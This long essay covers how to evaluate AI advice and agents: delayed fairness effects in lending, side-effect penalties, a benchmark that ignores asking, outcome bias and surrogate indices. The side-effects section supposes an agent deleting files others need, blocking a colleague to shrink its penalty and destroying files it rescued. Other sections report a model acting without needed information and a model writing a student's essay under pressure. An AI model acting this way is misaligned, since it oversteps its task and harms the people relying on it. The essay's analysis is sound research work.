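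A false alarm for one hospital patient could delay the response to another. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu and colleagues note that Epic's sepsis model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients while missing most of the sepsis cases. So many alerts can lead staff to ignore them. A score that grades each alert separately would leave out the resulting delay for other patients.

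### Loans that lower a group's credit scores

Some effects of a decision on a group appear only later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this with one round of bank lending. The bank uses each applicant's credit score to decide whether to lend. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them, so the bank's decisions change the scores it will see next time.

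In their simulation, repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the average change is:

Δ = 75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan therefore raises the borrower's score on average only if the probability of repayment is above two-thirds. At a probability of 0.6, it lowers the score by 15 points on average, even though the borrower will probably repay.

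To get the average change for a whole group, Liu and colleagues add up the changes for everyone who receives a loan, weighted by their share of the group. Suppose a group has four equally large sections, whose members repay with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Bank lends to people with p of at least | Share of the group with loans | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | +13.1 |
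| 0.7 | 50% | +15.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | +5.6 |
| 0.3 | 100% | −15.0 |

As a bank lends to more of a group, the group gains at first, then gains less, and finally loses. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when the probability of repayment, p, is 0.8, so it would lend only to the first section. Lending to the second as well would make the group better off, but lending to everyone would leave it worse off than no lending.

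Fairness rules move the bank along this curve. One common rule, demographic parity, requires it to lend to the same share of each group. If one group has lower scores, the bank may have to lend to many people in that group who are likely to default. An evaluation on the day of the decision would show equal lending rates, but the group's scores would fall only later, after borrowers defaulted.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of black applicants. When a default cost ten times as much, demographic parity did not lower it, because the bank lent so cautiously that loans still helped the group on average even at equal lending rates. Another rule, which requires equal lending rates among people who would repay, did not lower the group's average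 score in either case. In other settings, that rule can do harm or lead the bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would without any rule.

These results aren't a general argument against fairness rules. If the bank underestimates how many members of a group would repay, it lends them too little, and a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. The main version of the model also assumes that people refused a loan experience no change on average, but someone who can't start a business or finish a degree without a loan may lose far more than a few points. Credit scores are also a narrow measure of well-being, since a loan that lowers a borrower's score by 15 points on average might still pay for something valuable.

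Later work extended the idea to other settings and longer chains of decisions. The survey *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes models in which selection changes a group's later qualifications, in which customers leave a service that treats them badly, and in which college admissions affect later hiring. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) uses training to look for the most accurate model that also meets limits on its delayed impact. This requires data on what happened to people after earlier decisions, which many organisations don't collect.

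A fairer policy can also be better for the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare policies that trade off the lender's losses against fairness. On data from before deployment, none of these policies is better than another on both measures. But each policy changes the population of borrowers the lender will face later. When Valdrighi and colleagues evaluate each policy on the population it produces, a fairer policy is sometimes better on one measure and no worse on the other.

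The 2018 figures suggest how this can happen. At p = 0.8, the bank breaks even on a loan, but the borrower gains 30 points on average, which can make a later loan to that person more profitable. Valdrighi and colleagues prove a version of this result for policies that aim to help the worst-off group. A policy that aims to make the groups equal may also lend less to the better-off group, so the lender's gain from one group has to outweigh its loss on the other.

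Their analysis also shows that a lender can improve its results while borrowers become worse off. A lender scored on how accurately it predicts repayment makes fewer mistakes when its earlier decisions have pushed borrowers into serious financial trouble, because those borrowers are easier to classify. Like the 2018 study, this analysis assumes a rule for how loans change people's scores and does not follow real borrowers through successive loans.

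### Penalising the side effects of an agent

An AI agent can cause side effects without a person acting on its advice. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space might delete files that somebody else needs. Developers could penalise that mistake, but they can't list every side effect in advance.

Attainable utility preservation, a method that Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed, penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve afterwards. The developers choose k auxiliary goals in addition to the main task, and change the agent's reward to:

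R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/k) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is how well the agent could still achieve auxiliary goal i after that choice, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the agent can delete old files for a reward of 1 or move them to an archive for a reward of 0.9. One auxiliary goal is to recover an old file, and the other is to run a program. The agent's ability to achieve the first goal is 1 if it does nothing, 0 if it deletes the files and 0.9 if it archives them. Neither action affects the second goal. The average change is 0.5 for deleting and 0.05 for archiving. With λ at 0.5, deleting is worth 0.75 and archiving 0.875, so the agent archives the files, but it would delete them if λ were below about 0.22.

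The penalty counts both increases and decreases in what the agent could do, which discourages it from gaining abilities it doesn't need for the task. However, the penalty reflects other people's interests only if the auxiliary goals happen to include them. It can also miss harm that builds up across many agents. In the road example, each driver sent to road B slows every other driver there by only 1/50 of a minute, so a penalty calculated for one recommendation at a time would be very small.

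The result also depends on the baseline against which the agent's action is compared. Measuring change from the start of the task would penalise the agent for changes that other people make. If a colleague tried to delete their own file, the agent could reduce its penalty by stopping them. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted avoids this problem, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own good work. For example, an agent that rescued files from a failing disk could then destroy them to bring the world closer to the baseline.

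The formula above instead compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. This removes the reason to undo past actions, but makes delayed effects harder to count. Suppose the agent starts a process that will delete the files in an hour. Once the process is running, the files will also disappear if the agent does nothing, so it isn't penalized for letting the process continue. It can be penalized only for starting the process, and only if its estimates of Qᵢ take the later deletion into account.

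### A benchmark that gives no credit for asking

An agent that lacks important information can avoid some side effects by asking before it acts. Developers have more reason to build agents that ask if benchmarks reward asking. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) examined whether the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools, does so. Its multi-turn part has 800 tasks, each with a simulated user who follows a fixed script.

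In half of these tasks, the benchmark withholds information the model needs at one point in the conversation. For example, a user might ask the model to buy shares without naming the company. By the benchmark's own definition, the model should ask for the missing information. But the scoring program skips that turn, so it neither rewards asking nor penalizes guessing. The script supplies the information on the next turn whether or not the model asked. If the model then asks for confirmation when it should act, it fails the whole task.

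The loss from leaving this out can be large. Suppose a guess is right 60% of the time, and a correct purchase scores 1 while a wrong one scores −5. Guessing then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 on average. If asking always leads to the right purchase and the delay subtracts 0.1, asking scores 0.9. The benchmark treats guessing and asking the same on the turn where the model chooses, although a wrong guess can cause the model to fail the task if it disrupts a later step.

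Liu and Han scored models' decisions to act or hold back using 223 pairs of tasks from the benchmark, in which the same request appears once with the information and once without it. They averaged how often a model acted when it had the information and how often it held back when it didn't. A model that always acts and one that never acts would both score 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models on this measure, at 80.7%, but came sixth on the official score for the tasks with missing information. Qwen3.6-27B led on the official score and came fifth on the new measure, at 77.1%. The top models scored too close together for their exact order to be certain, but the official score clearly did not reflect how well models made this decision.

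Liu and Han also instructed GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions. It then acted more often both when it had the information and when it didn't, so its decision score barely changed (up 1.1 points, 95% confidence interval −2.5 to 4.8). But its official score rose by 13.5 and 16 points on the two types of task with missing information. An instruction to ask first raised Gemma 4 31B's decision score by 4.5 points but lowered its official score in three of the four task categories.

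Liu and Han examined the 83 tasks that GPT-5.4 failed without the instruction and passed with it. In about 55% of them, the model had originally asked for the information and received it, but then stopped calling tools on a later turn. With the instruction, it kept working, so the higher official score did not come from rewarding guesses directly. Some of the gain may reflect a real improvement in finishing tasks, which a user would value. But a developer who used the official score to choose between the two versions would not learn that the instruction had made the model more likely to act without the information it needed.

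The actions took place in a simulation, and the measure counts any attempt to change something the user asked about, even if the change would be easy to reverse. It also doesn't estimate how much harm a wrong action would do. A benchmark could give more weight to actions that are hard to undo, and use a simulated user who can answer the model's questions. Finding harms that its designers didn't anticipate would still require monitoring agents after release.

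## Telling a good decision from a lucky outcome

The main objection to judging advice by its outcomes is that outcomes also depend on luck. If a doctor recommends an operation that 95% of patients survive and the patient dies, the death doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong. Similarly, winning the lottery doesn't prove that buying the ticket was a wise decision.

Decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, separates the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. A decision's quality depends on what the decision-maker knew, or could have found out, at the time. Its outcome also depends on events that nobody could foresee. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and argued that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

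In *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Helzner (2026) writes that making a good decision involves working out the possible consequences of each alternative, judging how likely each consequence is and how good or bad it would be, and choosing based on both. A decision-maker can also go wrong earlier, by overlooking a better alternative or failing to gather information that was easy to get. An adviser also has to find out what the other person values.

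### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge the quality of a decision separately from the quality of its outcome. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead.

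The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, surgery gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years of life, compared with 10 years in pain without it. Whether the extra years justify the risk depends on how he feels about the chance of dying soon, not on how the operation turned out.

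Across seven such pairs of cases, the students rated decisions with good outcomes 0.70 points higher on average. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher.

The original experiment had only twenty students, and each rated both versions of every case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it online with 692 people, and had different people rate the successes and the failures. The bias appeared again, even among people who said outcomes should not count.

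Evaluators who ask experts to grade advice therefore have good reason to hide the outcome from them. Hindsight feedback relies on raters knowing the outcome, so each rating partly reflects luck, and only a large number of ratings can show whether the advice was good.

Outcomes are sometimes relevant, though. Baron and Hershey told their raters the true odds, which evaluators of real advice seldom know. If the hospital's death rate might be 25% instead of 8%, a death is some evidence for the higher figure. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck and replacing them, where a draw is informative only if you don't already know how many of the cards are red. They add that outcomes can also provide clues about what a decision-maker knew. If we know only that a decision ended in disaster, it is reasonable to suspect that somebody made it badly.

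### How many cases it takes

Suppose advice policy A succeeds 60% of the time and policy B succeeds 50% of the time. If evaluators try each policy on one person, A does better 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5), B does better 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), and they tie the other 50% of the time.

One failure is therefore weak evidence. Say an evaluator thinks an AI system is equally likely to be following A or B, and then sees its advice fail once. The probability that it is following A falls from 50% to:

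(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 44%

Over many cases, good and bad luck tend to cancel out. With n people per policy, the standard error of the difference between the two success rates (the typical size of the error due to chance) is:

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = √(0.49 / n)

With 100 people per policy, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and B still comes out ahead about 7% of the time. To reach 80% power at the 5% significance level, the evaluators need:

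n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 385 people per policy

The value 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people:

| Success rates | People needed per policy |
|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 60% and 55% | about 1,530 |
| 60% and 58% | about 9,490 |
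| 60% and 59% | about 37,800 |

The calculation assumes that one person's luck is unrelated to another's. If an AI system advised 385 people to buy the same company's shares in the same month, one surprise about the company could decide all 385 outcomes. The evaluators would then have closer to one independent case than 385. They would need to track the results of the system's advice about many companies over many months, or average out the luck by simulating the same decision repeatedly.

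Rare disasters are also easy to miss. If a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining each person who follows it, there is about a 68% chance that none of 385 people who follow it will be ruined. A reviewer who examined the advice might notice the risk immediately.

How evaluators record outcomes matters as much as the number of cases. In Helzner's example, an insurer must choose between ordinary handling and specialist review for each claim. If the insurer labels every decision by how the claim turned out, a careless decision counts as correct whenever the claim happens to stay simple.

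Suppose a review costs $500 and saves $5,000 on any claim that would otherwise have become complicated. If a claim has a 20% chance of becoming complicated, a review saves $1,000 on average, so it is worth the $500. But a system that never recommended a review for such claims would match the labels 80% of the time, while a system that always recommended one would match them only 20% of the time. Comparing average costs correctly favors the second system because it accounts for how much each mistake costs, which the labels leave out.

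### Testing whether choices are coherent

Evaluators who can't wait for outcomes can check whether an AI system's choices are consistent with one another. Helzner's standard for this is subjective expected utility (SEU). A decision-maker who follows SEU assigns each possible consequence a probability and a utility, which is a number for how good it would be. For each option, they multiply each utility by its probability and add up the results, then choose the option with the highest total.

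Some violations of this standard are easy to detect. Baron and Hershey used gambles that make a good example:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $200 for certain | 80% chance of $300 |
| Choice 2 | 25% chance of $200 | 20% chance of $300 |

If winning nothing has a utility of 0, option 1 is better in the first choice when u($200) > 0.8 × u($300). In the second, it is better when 0.25 × u($200) > 0.20 × u($300). Dividing both sides by 0.25 turns the second condition into the first. Someone who takes the certain $200 and then prefers the 20% chance of $300 therefore violates SEU, whatever their attitude to risk. An evaluator can give an AI system many such pairs of choices without needing an answer key or waiting to see how any gamble turns out.

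Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, proposes a graded measure in place of a pass or fail, and illustrates it with decisions by language models. The measure comes from a formula for the probability that a decision-maker chooses option i:

P(i) = exp(α × EUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(α × EUⱼ)

EUᵢ is the expected utility of option i, and the sum covers all the options. *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026) interprets α as a measure of how consistently choices track expected utility. If α is 0, the decision-maker chooses at random. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, the decision-maker picks the better one 73% of the time when α is 10 and 99% of the time when α is 50.

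Coherent choices can still be bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, expected utility theory is a minimal account of rationality that sets aside whether someone's beliefs and desires are reasonable. An AI medical assistant built on the false assumption that antibiotics cure colds could consistently recommend them, and a shopping assistant could consistently recommend the product with the highest commission.

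Evaluators learn more when a system fails such a test than when it passes. If a system's choices contradict each other, no single set of beliefs and values can justify all of them, at least for anyone who accepts SEU as the standard. Helzner acknowledges that SEU's scope is disputed and recommends using this kind of test to supplement measures of accuracy.

### Scoring conduct against experts' criteria

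Another way to score advice without waiting for outcomes is to have experts write a rubric, which is a list of things an answer should or shouldn't do. A person or an AI model then checks each answer against it. HealthBench, for example, uses rubrics written by physicians to grade conversations about health.

The *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners developed, applies this approach across health, learning, relationships, money and other areas of life. Each of its 809 criteria describes something a model might do in a conversation. A model passes 460 of them by doing something helpful, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and the other 349 by avoiding something harmful, such as encouraging excessive use.

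The criteria come from 26 benchmarks, some existing and others submitted by outside experts. A language model turned this material into draft criteria, which the project's own experts revised. For each criterion, another model wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version. A simulated user then talked to each of ten AI models for up to six turns, trying to provoke a failure. A further model judged the 48,540 conversations.

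| | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Users' agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models differed more in avoiding harm (from 29.8% to 68.4%) than in being helpful (from 59.2% to 75.1%). In one conversation, a simulated student facing a deadline asked for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay. Because the simulated users pushed for failures, these figures don't measure how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use.

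The judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but the experts often disagreed with one another. On the four criteria that several experts rated, their agreement ranged from barely better than chance (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) to moderate (0.54). Agreement was lowest on whether a model had supported a user's learning. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested. Luna and another GPT-5.6 model had the two highest overall scores on both types of criteria, so the comparison would be worth repeating with a judge from a different company.

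These checks test whether the judge applies the criteria correctly, not whether people are better off with a model that meets those criteria. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* acknowledges that the scores do not directly measure later effects on users, and calls linking them to real outcomes "an essential next step".

One of ImpactBench's sources has the same gap. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions about seven aspects of a good life, including health, relationships, money and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed answers, and some of these test knowledge of subjects such as anatomy. AI judges score answers to the rest using 25 yes-or-no questions. The best of 28 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out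 of 100.

Hilliard and colleagues write that their benchmark lacks a longitudinal component and that, because flourishing is gradual, finding out whether people flourish because of a model's advice would require following them over time. A score of 72 therefore measures how well a model's answers match the benchmark's idea of a good life, not how much better anyone's life became.

### What each approach can get wrong

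Scoring the process is quick, and it doesn't penalise a decision-maker for bad luck. It is also the only fair way to judge a single decision, such as the physician's choice to operate, because one outcome is weak evidence of how good the decision was. But every process score depends on a theory of what helps people, and experts' theories can be wrong or conflict.

Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark and ImpactBench differ on when a model should hold back. The first gives the minimum score both to harmful answers and to useless ones that defer or fail to address the question. ImpactBench counts diagnosing an illness or recommending medication without a clinician's involvement as harmful. A model that only told a worried patient to see a doctor could therefore fail the first benchmark and pass several criteria on the second. More grading can't settle which benchmark is right, but a trial could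 do so by comparing the health of people who receive each kind of answer.

Counting faith as one of the seven aspects of a good life builds a theory about what makes people flourish into the score. Hilliard and colleagues build on a framework by the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele, who treats religious community as a route to flourishing but not as a main component of it. They added faith partly because research found that people active in a church tended to flourish more. But people who are already doing well may be more likely to join a church, so this finding doesn't show that advice which scores well on faith makes people's lives better.

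Outcome evidence supports some of ImpactBench's criteria better than others. The exam results in the Turkish mathematics trial are a good reason to mark a model down for doing a student's work. But the trial's tutor version met that criterion and still did not help students learn more.

There is much less evidence for a criterion against making people's decisions for them. In another ImpactBench conversation, a user couldn't decide whether to move for a new job and kept demanding a definite answer. The model eventually told the user to turn the job down, and ImpactBench presents this as a failure. But some people who ask for a recommendation may be better off getting a good one. The user was simulated and nobody took or refused the job, so the conversation can't show which response would have helped.

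Grading more answers doesn't correct an error in the graders' theory of what works. If experts wrongly prefer policy B, which succeeds 50% of the time, to policy A, which succeeds 60% of the time, grading 385,000 answers will favour B just as grading 385 would, but with more apparent certainty. Following 385 people under each policy would very probably show that A succeeds more often. The Nigerian study of care plans had this problem, because more ratings from the academic or the treating physicians could not have shown which group was right.

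Evaluators can use outcomes to find mistakes in a theory, but only if they measure the right outcomes for long enough. A two-week trial can't show that advice works if its benefits take ten years to appear, and a process score based on good long-term research may be the better guide in the meantime. When evaluators have outcomes from enough people, they can use them to test the experts' criteria, drop the criteria that don't predict better results, and score new answers with the rest.

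## Predicting late outcomes from early measurements

People often have to make a decision before they can observe its late outcomes. A company may need to choose between two versions of a product this month, even though its goal is to have more customers still using the product next year. Researchers therefore look for a surrogate, an earlier measurement that stands in for the late outcome. The MASAI trial, for example, used interval cancers instead of deaths. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome in *The Surrogate Index*. They first published the method as a working paper in 2019, and many technology companies have since adopted it.

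### Building a surrogate index

The method needs two sets of data. One comes from an experiment that has run just long enough to supply early measurements. The other is a set of historical records that include the same early measurements and the late outcome, but not who received the treatment. Researchers use the records to learn how the early measurements predict the late outcome, and then predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment.

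Let A be 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for everyone else. In this section, S stands for a person's early measurements, X for what researchers knew about the person beforehand, and Y for the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome among people in the historical records with the same S and X:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, historical records]

If the experiment assigned the treatment at random, the estimated long-term effect is:

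Estimated effect = average μ(S, X) with treatment − average μ(S, X) without it

The calculation is easy when the historical relationship is linear. Suppose that in past records, each extra point on a mathematics test is associated with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point on a reading test with a 0.2 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 5, researchers can use the index to predict, years before the students finish school, that their chance of finishing will rise by 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.2 percentage points.

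Athey and colleagues prove that the method gives the true average effect under three assumptions. In the table, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Y(1) and S(1) are the values of Y and S that a person would have with the treatment, and Y(0) and S(0) are the values without it. P indicates which of the two datasets a person belongs to.

| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfounded treatment | A ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)), given X, in the experiment | Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it |
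| Surrogacy | A ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment | For people with the same early measurements and background, knowing who got the treatment does not help to predict the late outcome |
| Comparability | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | People with the same early measurements and background have the same pattern of late outcomes in both datasets |

The historical records must also include people like those in the experiment, or there is nothing to base the prediction on.

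Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. Researchers can't test the other two when they make the prediction, because the experiment has no late outcomes yet and the historical records don't show who was treated.

Surrogacy fails if the treatment affects the outcome in a way that the early measurements don't capture. Smaller classes, for example, might improve social skills, which affect later earnings but don't show up in test scores. Adding more early measurements makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. If the historical advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who aren't interested, so the advertiser will predict too many purchases. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the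 error.

### A test on nine years of job-training data

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. Several counties had run randomised trials of it, and researchers had followed the participants for 36 quarters (nine years), so the programme's long-term effect was already known.

The trial in Riverside county, which assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, served as the new experiment. The historical records covered 13,725 people from the trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, regardless of whether they had been in the programme. The early measurements were each person's employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters.

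In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over the 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two early estimates of this figure, one based on the assumption that the average effect so far will last and the other on the surrogate index.

| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
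| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The effect on employment was large at first and then faded, so the average over the first six quarters was nearly twice the nine-year figure. The index came much closer because the historical records showed how far early employment carried over into later years. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, compared with a true gain of $249. Athey and colleagues also report that the index reduced the standard error of the employment estimate by 35%. The error is smaller because the index leaves out changes in later employment that are unrelated to the early measurements.

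The test was easier than a real prediction would be. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the 36-quarter average. Researchers who stopped after a year would have predicted 4.7 points and could not have known that this was too low. The 36-quarter average also includes the first six quarters, which contributed about 2 of the 6.4 points (11.7 × 6/36), so the index had to predict only the other 4.4.

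With the full data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up reasonably well, since among people with the same six-quarter record and background, the treatment and control groups differed by only 0.4 points in long-run employment, which could easily be chance. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked 1.1 points less over the nine years than similar people elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. The prediction could still be accurate because a difference that affects everyone in Riverside equally cancels out when we subtract the control group's outcome from the treatment group's. A difference that mainly affected the people who found work early would not cancel out.

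Most of the index's precision comes from the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Without comparability, the range is from a loss of 7.6 to a gain of 19.4. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies. An index that had predicted the effects of ten job-training programmes would be a reasonable guide to the eleventh, even though nobody could prove the assumptions for that one in advance.

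### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves an early measurement that predicts good outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. For an invented example, suppose a developer makes a chatbot more agreeable. S is how satisfied users are with its advice, Y is how well their decisions turn out, and A is 1 for users who get the update:

Y = 0.5S − A

Nobody in the historical records had the update, so A is 0 in every record, and each extra point of satisfaction goes with half a point of benefit. The update raises satisfaction by 1, so the index predicts a gain of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but the true effect is 0.5 × 1 − 1 = −0.5.

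Surrogacy fails here because a user with the update ends up one point worse off than an equally satisfied user without it. Testing the update on more people would narrow the confidence interval but leave the estimate just as biased.

More generally, suppose that each unit of S is worth γ, the treatment raises S by ΔS, and it also changes the outcome by δ in ways that S does not capture. Then:

True effect = γΔS + δ

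The index estimates only γΔS, so it gets the direction wrong if δ has the opposite sign and is larger than the predicted effect.

The paradox can also occur when the treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden cause of both the early measurement and the outcome can produce it. Suppose people with an extra hour of free time a day use an app for an extra hour a day. The free time itself makes them keep the app a month longer, but the extra use tires them of it and shortens their stay by 0.2 months. If free time is the only reason that use varies, people in the historical records who use the app for an extra hour will keep it 0.8 months longer. A redesign that adds an hour of use without giving anyone more free time would then be predicted to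 lengthen their stay by 0.8 months, but would actually shorten it by 0.2.

### How often short and long experiments agree

Reversals are possible, but people who run experiments for a living think they are uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The organisers drafted propositions beforehand, and the participants spent eight hours discussing and revising them. Their standard example was a company that changes how it ranks content and wants to predict from a week of data how many people will use the service each day six months later.

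Large platforms run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical one lasts three days to three months. Most participants did not see reversals between short-run and long-run effects as a common problem. They also thought that published accounts exaggerate how often reversals happen, because a reversal makes a more interesting story.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 A/B tests that compared 1,098 new versions of the algorithms that personalise what Netflix members see with the existing ones. If Netflix launched every version with a statistically significant improvement, an index based on the first 14 days would have led to the same decision as the measured effect over 63 days about 95% of the time.

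That figure sounds better than it is, because most versions didn't qualify for launch under either method. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79% also qualified at 63 days, and the index picked out 65% of all those that qualified. Together with the 95%, these percentages imply roughly the following for every 1,000 versions:

| | Qualified at 63 days | Did not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Index would launch | 62 | 17 |
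| Index would not launch | 34 | 887 |

A rule that never launched anything would have matched the 63-day decisions about 90% of the time. The 63-day metric is also a daily average that includes the first 14 days, so the index used data from 22% of the period it was predicting.

The index would never have made the worst mistake, which is launching a version that turns out significantly worse at 63 days. But by the percentages above, it would have launched only about 87 of the 1,098 versions. Even if those 87 results were independent, a true rate of harmful launches as high as 3% could produce none by chance.

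Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing is worth missing a third of the improvements. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to find as many improvements, and the shorter tests could allow up to four times as many tests. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones. The trade is sensible for a company choosing how to recommend films, because missing an improvement matters little. A hospital choosing between AI medical assistants would have more reason to worry about the rare version that does harm.

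Sigerson and colleagues cite similar evidence from other companies. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could find no experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. This is a strict definition of a reversal, because a real but small late effect might never reach significance. Google has found that the short-run effect is usually in the same direction as the long-run effect.

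Early and late measurements can agree on the direction of an effect but differ greatly on its size. When Pinterest tested badges, the increase in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. Participants said that on social media, a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its long-run effect on daily users. If such an effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day experiment shows only about 15% of it. A company that knew this could estimate the long-run effect of its next change by multiplying the seven-day result by about 6.7, provided that the effect built up at the same rate.

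A simple correction of this kind often works as well as a complicated index. Participants found it hard to improve on an autosurrogate, which uses the early value of a metric to predict its later value. They also preferred simple measures because managers want to know why a prediction changed, and lose trust in predictions that nobody can explain. An autosurrogate is less useful when the outcome is rare, such as a holiday booking, or when the product is entirely new.

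### Where effects reverse

The reversals that Sigerson and colleagues list are concentrated in a few areas, and changes to the quality of content are the best documented:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
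| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

In the first Facebook experiment, the minimal integrity holdout, the rules against clickbait and pages full of advertising mattered most. A company that judged the experiment after a month would have concluded that those rules were bad for business.

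These cases fit the formula for the surrogate paradox. Clickbait raises the early measurement immediately, because people click on it. It also lowers their trust in the service, but early activity doesn't capture this loss, which changes their behaviour only gradually. The loss can eventually outweigh the early gain. With Bing, worse results made people search more, so an evaluator who counted searches might have mistaken the damage for growing popularity.

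Participants also said that games that charge players aggressively can earn more at first and then lose revenue as players leave. They added that in Airbnb's pricing experiments, a bias related to how far ahead guests book can give short-run and long-run effects different signs.

Nobody knows how common reversals are across all product changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and long experiments are not a random sample. Teams usually stop an experiment early if it shows a very large effect in either direction, and they are especially quick to stop one that looks bad. A change that looks harmful for three weeks and helpful after a year, like Facebook's notifications, would often be cancelled before anyone saw the benefit. Companies also tend to reserve the longest experiments for their most important changes.

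### Learning from past experiments

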